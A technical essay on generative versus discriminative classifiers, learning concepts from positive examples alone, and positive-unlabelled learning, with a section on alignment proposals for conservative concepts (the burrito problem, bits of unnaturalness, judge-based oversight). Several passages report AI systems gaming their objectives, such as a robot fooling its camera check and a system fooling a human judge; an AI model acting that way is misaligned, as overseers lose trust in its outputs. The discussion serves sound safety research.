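Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, ran 2,835 experiments on nine text collections, with transformers of three sizes and training sets of 128 examples or more. Whether the old two-regime pattern appeared depended on the size of the network. With one layer, only the discriminative network kept improving as the data grew. With six layers, a text diffusion model led on small training sets and the discriminative network overtook it on larger ones. With twelve layers, the generative models again led on small training sets, but a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words, did best on large ones.

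They also corrupted the test texts by deleting or replacing words. The figures below give the share of words they could corrupt before each twelve-layer network's score fell by 10%.

| Network | Deleted words | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Language model, class first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The language model with the class first, the design that resisted shortcuts on CivilComments, tolerated noise worse than the discriminative network. It scores every word, so every corrupted word can affect its score. The two results are compatible because Kasa and colleagues tested random corruption, not a change in the relation between features and labels.

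The discriminative network also had the most dependable probabilities. On film reviews with five ratings, its confidence matched its accuracy well at every training-set size, while the masked language model needed a lot of data to do as well. The text diffusion model's design gave no graded probabilities. A language model that puts the class before the text must be run once per class. Putting the class last takes only one run, but it generally lowered accuracy when training data were scarce.

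Chen and colleagues found that not every generative image classifier was robust. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the diffusion classifier got 53.7% right and ResNet-50 got 45.5%, but their coarse-to-fine classifier got only 34.0%. They suggest that the diffusion model's robustness comes from being trained to remove noise, not from the generative objective. That may be true of sketches, but it cannot explain the gain on CivilComments, where the generative classifier was an ordinary language model.

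Their classifier did show one clear benefit of describing each class separately. They split ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five and trained on one group after the other. A ResNet-50 ended with 0% accuracy on the first group, because learning the new classes had overwritten the old ones. The generative classifier used a separate model for each group and got 72.4% on the first and 82.4% on the second.

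### Hybrids

The two families overlap. *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (2020) shows that logistic regression is a special case of naive Bayes used discriminatively. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) brings the density ratios of naive Bayes into a discriminative classifier. Fitted weights on those ratios could correct naive Bayes's double counting of "Hong" and "Kong".

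The joint energy model of Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues makes a hybrid out of an ordinary network. It treats each logit as the logarithm of a joint probability, up to a constant:

p(x, y = j) = exp(o_j(x)) / Z

p(x) = Σ_k exp(o_k(x)) / Z

Dividing the first line by the second gives the usual softmax, so the network still works as a classifier. Training raises log p(y | x) + log p(x), and the log p(x) term sets the level of the logits, which cross-entropy does not constrain. In the bell-curve example, this term would favour the shifted logits, which follow the class densities, over the original ones.

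Z sums exp(o_k(x)) over all classes and all possible inputs. Nobody can compute that sum for images, so training instead raises the level of the logits at real images and lowers it at images sampled from the current model. The sampling is slow and can make training unstable.

Any hybrid also has to balance a small term for the label against a much larger one for the image. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes about 3.3 bits. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so a model that needed 3 bits for each would use 9,216 bits. Describing the pixels 0.1% more efficiently would save about 9 bits, which is more than knowing the class could save. A generative model can therefore become very good at modelling images while making little use of the label.

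Chen and colleagues countered this by further training their model to give each image a higher probability under its true class and a lower one under a wrong class. This raised accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 83.3% to 88.7%, but lowered accuracy on sketches, which were unfamiliar to the model, from 36.0% to 34.8%.

### Typical of the data or a member of the class

A classifier that models the whole input does not necessarily learn the right concept. By Bayes' rule, a perfect model of p(x | y), combined with the right class priors, gives exactly the same label probabilities as a perfect discriminative classifier, including any reliance on shortcuts. The two approaches classify differently only because real models are imperfect, so a generative classifier's advantage on Waterbirds comes from how it learns from limited data.

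Nor does accurate classification require a good description of each class. Li and colleagues point out that one can mix any other distribution q into every class model:

new p(x | y) = λ p(x | y) + (1 − λ) q(x)

Suppose the model of each class is mixed with the same distribution q, so that a sample comes from the original model with probability λ and from q otherwise. If the classes are equally common, the classifier still picks the same class for every input, because q adds the same amount to each class's likelihood. If q produces pictures of teapots and λ is 0.001, about 999 out of 1,000 samples of "waterbird" are teapots, but the classifier is as accurate as before. In a CelebA experiment, a diffusion model reached 90% accuracy while its generated faces still had obvious flaws. As training continued, however, lower loss on new images went with higher accuracy, so the two are related in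 practice.

Even an accurate generative model describes its training data, including correlations that are not part of the concept. Suppose that 95% of the waterbirds in a training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In a model that has learned these frequencies, a land background favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. If a waterbird on land has features that favour "waterbird" by 1,000 to 1, the model classifies the picture correctly. If the photograph is blurred and those features favour "waterbird" by only 10 to 1, the model misclassifies it. In both cases the model assigns the picture a lower density than it would assign the same bird on water, although the bird is just as much a waterbird.

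Large backgrounds can make this worse, since a diffusion classifier adds up its errors over the whole image. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions. Altered backgrounds reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy far more than OpenCLIP's. The diffusion classifier was also more easily misled by the size of objects and the order in which a caption named them.

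The diffusion classifier was better than OpenCLIP at matching properties to objects. When shown two fruits, OpenCLIP matched one fruit with the other's colour 87% of the time, compared with 64% for the diffusion classifier. The experiment shows that a model of whole images can depend heavily on the background, but it doesn't repeat Li and colleagues' tests, because both models had learned from large collections of captioned images and neither had trained on the task.

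*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* describes work showing that diffusion classifiers tend to do better on concepts that are common in their training data, and that better coverage of rare concepts improves the results. Rarity lowers the density a generative model assigns to a kind of waterbird, even though it is still a waterbird.

A density also has no natural edge to mark where the class ends. In the bell-curve example, the density of the positives falls smoothly with distance from the centre.

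## Drawing a boundary from positive examples alone

A density has no edge, so something else has to determine where a class stops. Often the only evidence is a set of examples from the class. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, give the example of hospitals, which record confirmed diagnoses but leave healthy people unlabelled. They also quote Leslie Valiant, a founder of learning theory, who thought it reasonable to discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes but preferred not to discuss that of non-elephants.

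### A guess that is too large

In 1967 Mark Gold studied this problem as a game about languages, where a language is a set of strings. A teacher picks one set from a list of candidates that the learner knows, then presents its members one at a time. The teacher chooses the order and may repeat members, but must eventually present every one. After each example the learner guesses a set. The learner identifies the set in the limit if its guesses are correct from some point on. It doesn't have to know that it has reached that point.

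Suppose the candidates are "odd numbers from 3 to N", for every odd N, and "all odd numbers from 3 upwards". No learner can identify all of these from members alone. The teacher begins by presenting 3 over and over. This is a complete presentation of "3 to 3", so a successful learner must eventually guess it. The teacher then adds 5 and repeats 3 and 5 until the learner guesses "3 to 5", then adds 7, and so on. The teacher thus presents every odd number from 3 upwards, which is also one of the candidates, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on it.

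A learner that starts by guessing the infinite set has the opposite problem. If the true set ends at 19, every number the teacher presents still fits the guess. Positive examples can never contradict a guess that contains the whole true set and more, a problem that *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) calls over-generalization.

Negative examples solve the problem. If the teacher also presents labelled non-members, the learner can guess the infinite set until it sees an odd number above 3 that doesn't belong. From then on, it ends its guess just below the smallest such number it has seen. For example, once 21 appears as a non-member, the guess can't extend past 19.

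In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections of sets a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Leaving computability aside, every set L in the collection needs a finite "tell-tale" subset T, such that no other set in the collection contains T and lies strictly inside L. Once the learner has seen all of T, guessing L can't overgeneralize. The set "3 to 19" has the tell-tale {19}. The infinite set has none, because any finite subset of it also fits inside "3 to N" for some N.

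### Producing members without finding the edge

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed only the goal of Gold's game. Their learner has to produce new members of the set but doesn't have to identify the set. They proved that one learner can eventually do this without mistakes for any countable list of infinite candidate sets.

One of their examples uses arithmetic progressions of whole numbers, some endless in one direction and some in both. A version of Gold's argument shows that no learner can identify them all. But a learner that has seen 7 and 10 can safely produce 13, 16 and 19. The true progression may go up in steps of 1 or 3 and may or may not continue below 7, but it contains these numbers in every case.

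The inputs that belong to every candidate consistent with the examples form the closure. If S is the set of positive examples and H the collection of candidates, then

closure(S) = the intersection of all h in H that contain S

Sometimes the closure contains nothing new. Suppose each candidate is a progression plus an arbitrary finite set of extra numbers. Any sample might consist entirely of extras, so it doesn't force any other number to be a member. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method therefore has to generate elements that the sample doesn't guarantee are members. It goes through a growing part of the list, keeps each consistent candidate that lies inside all the earlier consistent ones, and generates from the last and smallest one it kept. From some point on, this candidate lies inside the true set, although the learner can't tell when it has reached that point.

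The learner may lose breadth, producing members from an ever thinner part of the true set. For some purposes that is fine. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) points out that a program that writes Python code only has to keep producing valid programs, and doesn't need to recover the language's complete grammar. Learning to do this could still take a very long time. *Language Generation* (2025) proves that for context-free languages, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no computable formula bounds the number of examples needed, even when the list of candidate languages is finite.

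### The closure as a classifier

Engineers need a guarantee that holds after a known number of examples. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning provides one for ordinary labelled data. In the positive-only version, the learner receives n random members of the concept and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule whose error rate on the full distribution D is at most ε. D includes non-members, which the learner never saw. Fitting the sample is not enough to meet this requirement, because the rule "everything is a member" fits any sample of members perfectly but gets every non-member wrong.

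The closure avoids this. If H contains the true concept, everything in the closure is a member, so a learner that outputs the closure makes no false positives. How cautious the learner is depends on H. In the number puzzle, suppose H consists of the three broader rules: all odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, and primes from 3 to 19. The closure of 3, 5, 13 and 19 is the primes from 3 to 19, so the learner can add 7, 11 and 17. If H also contains "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", the closure shrinks to those four numbers.

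The closure can also be far too large. If H contains only rules like "heavier than t grams", the closure of grapefruit weighing 300 to 500 grams is everything from 300 grams upwards, including the 5-kilogram object. Adding the rules "lighter than t grams" to H shrinks the closure of the same grapefruit to the range from 300 to 500 grams.

The closure can err only by leaving out members. Whether these errors become rare as the sample grows depends on the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. A collection of sets shatters a group of points if, for every subset of the group, some set in the collection contains that subset and none of the group's other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the collection can shatter, or infinity if there is no largest. Intervals on a line can shatter two points but not three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle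 one. In ordinary PAC learning, a finite VC dimension is enough for a guarantee even when H is infinite.

Learning from positives requires more. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, restate a theorem from a 1989 thesis by Gereb-Graus. If the learner may output any rule it likes, then

H is learnable from positives alone if and only if the finite intersections of sets in H have finite VC dimension

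Intersections matter here because the closure is itself an intersection, and it may be much more complicated than any single set in H.

### Rectangles work

A rule such as "between 300 and 500 grams and between 9 and 13 centimetres wide" describes a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes of weight and width. Two such rectangles overlap in another rectangle or not at all, so taking intersections adds only the empty set. The class of these rectangles has VC dimension 4. The closure of a sample is the smallest rectangle that contains it.

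The number of examples needed is easy to work out. Along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, mark off a strip that contains a share ε/4 of the positives. If the sample has at least one example in each strip, the smallest rectangle around the sample leaves out at most a share ε of the positives. The chance that n examples all miss a given strip is (1 − ε/4)^n, which is at most exp(−εn/4). The chance that they miss at least one of the four is therefore at most 4 exp(−εn/4). Setting this equal to δ gives

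n = (4/ε) ln(4/δ)

About 480 positive examples are enough for ε = 5% and δ = 1%, whatever the distribution. With 1,000 features, the rectangle has 2,000 sides instead of four, and the same argument shows that about 490,000 examples are enough.

This guarantee assumes that the concept is a rectangle. Heavier grapefruit are usually wider, so real grapefruit lie along a diagonal band. The smallest rectangle around them also contains a 490-gram object only 9 centimetres wide, which is too dense to be a grapefruit.

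### Half-planes fail

The positive side of a linear classifier is a half-plane with two features and a half-space with more. With one feature there is no problem, since the intersections are intervals.

With two features, the intersections of half-planes include every convex polygon. Given any number of points on a circle, a polygon with its corners at some of them contains those points and none of the others. (For one or two chosen points, a very thin polygon works.) The intersections can therefore shatter sets of any size, so their VC dimension is infinite and half-planes are not learnable from positives alone.

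A learner can fail when it sees only positive examples. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a circle and one of them, p, is chosen at random. The true concept is a half-plane that contains the other 999 points but not p. Half of all inputs are p, and the other half are spread evenly over the 999 members. A learner that receives 100 positive examples has seen at most 100 of the points, and p could be any of the rest.

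Suppose the learner counts a share q of the unseen points as members. With probability q this includes p, which costs an error of one half. The learner also leaves out a share 1 − q of the unseen members, who make up at least 45% of all inputs. Its expected error is then at least

0.5q + 0.45(1 − q)

which is never below 45%, whatever q is. Collecting more positives doesn't help in general, because the circle could have a million points. With ordinary labels the problem would be easy, since about half of the examples would be p with a negative label.

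Lee and colleagues describe the classical results as largely negative, with almost no interesting class learnable from positives alone. But these results require the learner to cope with any distribution, including artificial ones like the circle. More becomes learnable if the learner also has a pool of reasonably representative unlabelled inputs, or if it can ask questions. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) proves that intersections of a fixed number of half-spaces become learnable, with no false positives, if the learner can also ask whether inputs of its choice are members.

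### Learners that must choose from the class

The closure of a sample under half-planes is its convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the points. A linear probe can't output this hull because it can only represent a half-space. A learner that always outputs a member of H is called proper. In ordinary PAC learning, requiring a learner to be proper doesn't change which classes are learnable. In 2026, Ben-David and colleagues settled the decades-old question of which classes have proper learners when only positive examples are available.

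They illustrate the answer with a small class that contains {1}, {2}, and {1, 2, i} for every i from 3 upwards. After seeing both 1 and 2, a learner would ideally output their closure, {1, 2}, but this set isn't in the class. A proper learner can instead pick i at random from 3 to 102 and output {1, 2, i}. This set may include a wrong number, but any particular wrong number has at most a 1% chance of being included.

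The general condition, uniform exterior separability, requires that for each η > 0 there is a number M such that every positive sample has a list of M consistent hypotheses, and no input outside the sample's closure belongs to more than a fraction η of them. A class has a proper learner exactly when it meets this condition and has finite VC dimension. The learner picks a hypothesis from the list at random.

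Some classes have no deterministic proper learner, so the randomness is essential. In a follow-up, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) describe a class of VC dimension two for which the existence of such a learner can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC). This can only happen when the set of possible inputs is uncountable and extremely large. For countable sets, they give a combinatorial test for whether a deterministic proper learner exists.

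Random choice protects the learner only if the inputs don't depend on what it chose. If the learner outputs {1, 2, 57} and 57 is not a member of the concept, it will rarely encounter 57 by chance. But a system that searches the learner's set for a member other than 1 and 2 will find only 57.

### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky proposed conservative concepts for systems that search for members of a concept or build them. In his test case, the burrito problem, someone asks a powerful AI system for a burrito and wants a real one that is safe to eat. The system has seen five burritos and five other things. A simple rule that separates the two groups could easily include burritos that contain botulinum toxin. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin to the negative examples might not rule out ricin, and adding one with ricin might not rule out radioactive iodine.

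Because nobody can list every danger, Yudkowsky would have the system learn a simple rule that covers the five burritos and as few other objects as possible. None of the five contained poison, so a narrow enough rule might exclude poisons nobody had thought of.

If H contained every possible set of objects, the closure of the five burritos would be just those five, and the system could never make a sixth. Yudkowsky rules this out by requiring the rule to be simple, since a list of five exact arrangements of atoms is extremely long. This requirement limits the possible rules, as the choice of H does in the theorems. But he doesn't say how much simplicity to give up for a narrower rule, and the answer depends on the language used to measure simplicity. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is shorter than a definition of prime numbers, so a learner that counted words would choose the list. The Bayesian preference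 for small hypotheses is one way to set this tradeoff.

Some readers took the proposal to mean a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives, for example by counting each one as 100 times as bad as a false negative. The grapefruit classifier shows why this isn't enough. With those weights, it should answer "grapefruit" only when the odds are better than 100 to 1. Its log-odds are 0.05 (x − 275), so the threshold rises from 275 grams to

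275 + ln(100) / 0.05 = 367 grams

The 5-kilogram object, with log-odds of 236, still passes easily. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier in some sense aims to avoid false positives. He worries that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, and penalizing errors on that data more heavily doesn't remove the ambiguity.

He also wanted the concept to cover burritos in the world rather than images of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. The discussion of his proposal includes a real example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to reproduce that result. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, at a point where it looked inserted on camera. The group apparently solved the problem by also giving the robot the positions of its joints.

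Yudkowsky applied the same idea to plans. A conservative planner asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, because burritos are usually made that way, rather than build one with nanomachines. If an unusual step seemed much better, the planner could point it out and let the user decide.

### Bits of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor, in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, tried to measure how far a system departs from its examples. She imagines a nanofactory that prints burritos from files specifying the position of every atom. A generative model learns a distribution b from the files of ordinary burritos. Sampling from b and printing the result should be about as safe as making a burrito in the usual way. But the factory may not be able to print every kind of burrito, so the system actually samples from some other distribution f. The bits of unnaturalness of f are

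k = log₂ of the largest value of f(x) / b(x)

For example, suppose the factory can print only an eighth of the burritos that b produces, and f is b restricted to those. Each of those burritos is eight times as likely under f as under b, so k = 3.

The measure leads directly to a bound on harm. Let c(x) be the harm that burrito x causes, which may be zero but not negative. Since f(x) is at most 2^k b(x) for every x,

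Σ f(x) c(x) ≤ 2^k Σ b(x) c(x)

The expected harm therefore grows by a factor of at most 2^k. Suppose one ordinary burrito in ten million fatally poisons someone. With k = 3, the risk is at most 8 in ten million. With k = 20, the factor is 1,048,576, so the upper bound on the risk is about one in ten.

This bound is appealing because it holds for every c at once, so nobody has to say what the dangers are. However, b must be accurate, including for the rare burritos that cause most of the harm.

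Taylor raised several objections herself. The most practical is paralysis, because any new way of making burritos produces ones that the old ways rarely produced, even if they are harmless. If 20 independent details, such as which side the cook folds first, each go either way half the time in ordinary burritos, a machine that always does them the same way already has k = 20, the same score as a machine whose 20 bits of difference are dangerous.

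The bound also weakens when someone makes many burritos. If each has k = 3, ten independent burritos together can have up to 30 bits, and harm that depends on the whole batch could grow by a factor of about a billion. Taylor worries that a large batch could reveal most of f, and that a badly chosen f might contain a dangerous message. She suggests limiting how unnatural the process that chooses f can be as well.

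Even a single bit may be too much if a burrito has large, unpredictable effects on history. The good and bad effects of ordinary burritos roughly balance, but one bit is enough to remove every burrito whose long-run effects are good.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected that the measure can reward what it is supposed to prevent. In his example, a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of radioactive carbon-14 in the food chain, so all the training burritos are slightly radioactive. The radiation has faded by the time the system starts cooking, so no burrito it can make from ordinary ingredients matches the examples, and each one has infinite unnaturalness.

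Some training burritos had bits of tin foil, so b permits some metal. If the system has more options, it can fill its burritos with nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon, which raises the proportion of carbon-14 and lowers the measured unnaturalness. A reader objected that nanomachines are surely unnatural too. Armstrong answered that they are unlikely under b but not ruled out, because the amount of metal varied in the examples, whereas the radioactivity never did.

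He admits the story is contrived, but the mechanism is familiar from linear discriminant analysis, which gives more weight to features that vary less within a class. If an accidental feature never varies in the training data, it looks like part of the definition, and a sufficiently capable system may go to great lengths to reproduce it.

### Small volumes and one-class classifiers

Alex Turner, in *Open-Category Classification*, turned the demand for a narrow concept into a term in the loss. Turner would give a classifier of cats and dogs an extra "unknown" class and penalise it for the share V of the input space that it assigns to any known class:

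total loss = error on the labels + penalty for complexity + penalty for V

The penalty for V pulls the boundary in towards the examples, and the penalty for complexity stops it from shrinking to a contorted shape around each one. If new cats appear outside the boundary, the resulting errors push it outwards again.

V can be hard to compute. For a decision tree, counting is enough. A tree that answers "cat" whenever a single grey pixel, with values from 0 to 255, is above 200 assigns 55 of the 256 values to "cat", or 21%. For a neural network that classifies photographs, there are too many possible images to count. Random sampling doesn't help much either, because random images look like noise and almost none of them would fall inside a boundary around cats, whether it was tight or fairly loose. Turner suggests measuring volume in the compressed features of another network, but reports no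 experiments.

Volume also depends on the scale used. In grams, the range from 300 to 500 is twice as long as the range from 100 to 200. On a logarithmic scale it is shorter, because 500 is only 1.67 times 300, while 200 is twice 100. A learner that minimises volume would therefore prefer different rules depending on how the weights were recorded. Lee and colleagues analyse a version that avoids this problem by counting the unlabelled examples inside the boundary instead of measuring volume.

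Engineers already use a simpler method, the one-class classifier, to detect faults and fraud. One common type fits the smallest sphere that contains most of the positive examples, usually after converting them to features, and rejects everything outside. It would reject the 5-kilogram grapefruit. But it has no worst-case guarantee, because the example with 1,000 points also applies to discs: a very large disc can separate one point on a circle from the rest, just as a half-plane can.

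Spheres in many dimensions also contain a great deal of empty space. In 100 dimensions, 99.997% of a ball's volume lies in the outer tenth of its radius, so even if the examples are close together in most respects, the sphere around them can contain mostly things that resemble none of them. A reader of Taylor's post made a similar point about burritos. Of all the arrangements of atoms that are closer to one training burrito than any other training burrito is, the vast majority would be toxic. A fatal dose of botulinum is a tiny part of a burrito, so staying close to the examples is useful only if the measure of distance gives enough weight to the differences that matter.

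### Would a good judge be enough?

Paul Christiano, another alignment theorist, doubted that conservative concepts add much. He considered it hopeless to give a system examples and rely on it to extend the word "burrito" to new cases as people intended. Alternatively, people can define a burrito as whatever some evaluation process would accept given enough time, and reward the system for producing things that the process accepts. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, this reward already encourages the system to learn and use it, so nobody has to build in conservatism separately.

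This moves the difficulty to the judge, and Christiano accepted that building a good enough one would take major research. He thought the judge had some advantages. If it checks only one burrito in a hundred, it can use 50 times as much computation on each check as the system used to make the burrito. It can also examine plans before the system carries them out, and inspect the computation that produced them.

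Yudkowsky replied that a rule can assign good probabilities to every example so far and still give its highest probability to something strange. If the positives are fresh burritos and the negatives are stale ones, a system that maximises the learned probability might remove every trace of staleness and end up with something far outside the range of fresh burritos. It might also find an object whose appearance makes a human judge suddenly certain it is a burrito. Christiano thought that how hard these things are to learn was an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come too late, because simple systems could do well on tests that resembled their training data and still fail when it mattered.

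In Gold's game, a learner that sees only positive examples can keep a guess that is too large forever. If a judge examines what the system makes, the system's mistakes become negative examples exactly where its concept is too broad. This is an advantage over learning from only five burritos and a narrow rule, but it depends on the judge recognising the mistake and on the first bad burrito not doing irreparable damage. Conservatism would be most useful before the judge has seen anything like the new burrito, which is also when the judge is least reliable.

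### Searching inside the boundary

Yudkowsky also warned that a simple, narrow concept might still include dangerous members, and that a powerful search could find them. Suppose a boundary admits a billion possible burritos, and a thousand of them are poisonous. A system that picks one at random will make a poisonous burrito about once in a million times. A system that searches for the burrito that keeps longest could make a poisonous one every time, if the poison is also a preservative.

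Moving the boundary inwards reduces the number of poisonous burritos but may not remove them all. Taylor's measure limits the search itself. If a system draws eight burritos from b and keeps the best, no burrito becomes more than eight times as likely as before, so k is at most 3 bits. If it keeps the best of a million, k can reach about 20 bits, and the bound is nearly useless for a harm that occurs naturally once in ten million burritos.

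## Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Few learners have only positive examples. A hospital with a list of diagnosed patients usually also has records of its other patients, some of whom have the same disease without knowing it. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier on known positives and a pool of unlabelled inputs. The pool shows how common each kind of input is, though not which inputs are members of the concept. Combined with the known positives, this is enough to learn many concepts, including half-planes, that can't be learned from positives alone.

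### A database without negatives

In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) worked with TCDB, a database of over 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. They searched SwissProt, a general protein database, for proteins that belonged in TCDB but were missing from it. If asked for examples of proteins not involved in this signalling, a biologist could only answer "all other proteins". Using the rest of SwissProt as negatives would train the classifier to reject the proteins they hoped to find.

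Their method assumes that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Let c be the share of positives that have a label. Only positives have labels, and a positive's features don't affect its chance of having one, so

p(labelled | x) = p(labelled | positive, x) × p(positive | x) = c × p(positive | x)

Dividing by c gives the correction:

p(positive | x) = p(labelled | x) / c

Engineers can therefore train an ordinary classifier to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones, then divide its output by c, the fraction of positives that have labels. If c is a quarter and the classifier gives a protein a 20% chance of being labelled, the protein has an 80% chance of being positive. Dividing by c doesn't change the candidates' ranking, so someone who only wants the most promising ones doesn't need to know c.

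To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over labelled examples held back from training. An input that is certainly positive has a chance of exactly c of being labelled, but the estimate is too low when some positives look like negatives. In the earlier bell-curve example, the probability of being positive averages only 0.78 over the positives, so the estimate of c would be about 22% too low and the corrected "probability" for a clear positive would be 1.29.

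The proteins overlapped little enough for the method to work. Elkan and Noto used 2,453 records from TCDB and 4,906 from SwissProt. They had already identified by hand the 348 SwissProt records that belonged in TCDB, so they could check the results. A classifier trained with all the true labels was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 95.0% for dividing by c.

A second version of the method gave 95.7%. It trains on each unlabelled record twice, once as a positive with weight w and once as a negative with weight 1 − w, where

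w = [(1 − c) / c] × p(labelled | x) / (1 − p(labelled | x))

For the protein above, w is 0.75, slightly less than 0.8, because the missing label is weak evidence that the protein is negative. The best earlier method, which searched for good weights by trial and error, gave 94.7% and required training hundreds of classifiers.

### When the labels are not a random sample

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give several reasons to doubt the random-sample assumption. Whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on income and on how bad the symptoms are, and whether someone clicks on an advertisement depends on where it appears on the page. In general,

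p(labelled | x) = e(x) × p(positive | x)

where e(x) is the chance that a positive with features x has a label. The data determine only the product. If one person in ten with a mild cough has a diagnosis, perhaps everyone with a mild cough has the disease and doctors find a tenth of the cases. Or perhaps a tenth have it and doctors find them all.

This bias does not always change how examples are ranked. If the positives that most resemble negatives are also the least likely to be labelled, p(positive | x) and e(x) rise together, and sorting by p(labelled | x) still puts the most likely positives first. When that condition fails, according to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current methods either estimate e(x) for each example or make overly restrictive assumptions about how examples get their labels.

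### Subtracting the positives from the pool

Later methods changed the training loss instead of correcting the output. Let a be the class prior, the share of all inputs that are positive. With ordinary labels, the expected loss is

a × L₊(positives) + (1 − a) × L₋(negatives)

where L₊ is the average loss when the right answer is "positive" and L₋ is the average loss when it is "negative". PU learners have no labelled negatives with which to compute the second term. But the pool is a mixture of the two classes in proportions a and 1 − a, so

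(1 − a) × L₋(negatives) = L₋(pool) − a × L₋(positives)

The right-hand side treats the whole pool as negative and then subtracts the share of the loss that comes from positives hidden in it. The labelled positives stand in for the hidden ones. Putting this into the expected loss gives

a × L₊(positives) + L₋(pool) − a × L₋(positives)

For any fixed classifier this estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, even when the classes overlap.

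The third term can push the estimated loss below zero during training, although no real loss can be negative. Suppose that a is 0.5 and that a large network memorises its labelled positives, giving each a log-odds of +20 for "positive" and everything else −20. The first two terms are almost zero and the third is −0.5 × 20, so the estimated loss is −10. The estimate falls further as the network becomes more confident about the labelled positives. On new inputs, this network classifies every positive as negative, and its true loss is +10.

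Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, repaired this with one change. The last two terms together estimate the loss on negatives, which cannot be below zero, so they replaced them with

max(0, L₋(pool) − a × L₋(positives))

In training, when the difference falls below zero on a batch of examples, the algorithm takes a step that raises it again.

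They tested the repair by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. With the unbiased estimate, the training loss went below zero and the test loss rose. With the repaired estimate, the training loss levelled off, and the network ended with a lower test loss than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits, all labelled. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on these two estimators.

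A pool can be worth a surprising number of labelled negatives. Kiryo and colleagues cite a theoretical comparison in which PU learning has the tighter error bound, for models that are not too flexible, when

a/√(positives) + 1/√(pool size) < (1 − a)/√(negatives)

With a = 0.5, 1,000 positives and a pool of 60,000, this holds for up to about 630 labelled negatives. However, both the unbiased estimate and its repair need the value of a. Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with values up to 20% too high or too low, and the low values generally did more harm.

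### One data set, many priors

The positives and the pool often fail to determine a. Imagine a disease whose patients have either a rash or a fever, in equal numbers. In the whole population, 30% of people have a rash, 30% have a fever and 40% have neither. Two very different accounts fit these figures:

| | Rash | Fever | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed patients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whole population | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
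| Healthy people, if a = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy people, if a = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance of disease, if a = 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of disease, if a = 0.2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If the prior is 0.6, everyone with a rash or a fever has the disease, but if it is 0.2, only a third of them do, and a classifier that picks the more likely class should call everyone healthy. More patients and a larger pool would only make the first two rows more precise.

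Every prior between 0 and 0.6 fits. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) gives the general recipe, which is to move some of the supposed positives into the negative class. If a prior of a fits with negatives distributed as p(x | −), then for any k between 0 and 1 a prior of ka also fits, with negatives distributed as

[(1 − k) a p(x | +) + (1 − a) p(x | −)] / (1 − ka)

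Setting k to 1/3 turns the third row of the table into the fourth.

The ranking of inputs is the same in all these accounts. Bayes' rule gives

p(+ | x) = a × p(x | +) / p(x)

and the positives and the pool determine the fraction on the right. What they leave open is a, which scales every label probability up or down together and so moves inputs across the boundary.

### Assumptions that settle the prior

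Since no label probability can be greater than 1, the prior a cannot exceed the smallest value of p(x) / p(x | +). In the example, this limit is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Most methods for estimating the prior assume that a equals this limit.

This amounts to assuming irreducibility, which means that the distribution of negatives is not a mixture containing the distribution of positives. The negatives for a = 0.2 violate this assumption, because (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) is half (0.5, 0.5, 0) and half (0, 0, 1). Irreducibility therefore leaves only a = 0.6. Bekker and Davis list stronger assumptions that imply it. One is that some region, called an anchor set, contains only positives, such as people with a combination of symptoms that no other disease causes. The share of people in that region who have a diagnosis then equals c. The strongest assumption is that positives and negatives never overlap.

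These are assumptions about negatives that nobody has labelled, so PU data can't confirm them. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that irreducibility fails when every input could be either positive or negative. (With a continuous feature it can still hold if the label probability gets arbitrarily close to 1 somewhere, as in the bell-curve example.) The size of the resulting error follows from Bayes' rule, because

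p(x) / p(x | +) = a / p(+ | x)

If no combination of symptoms makes the disease more than 50% likely, the smallest value of this ratio is 2a, and the estimated prior is twice the true one.

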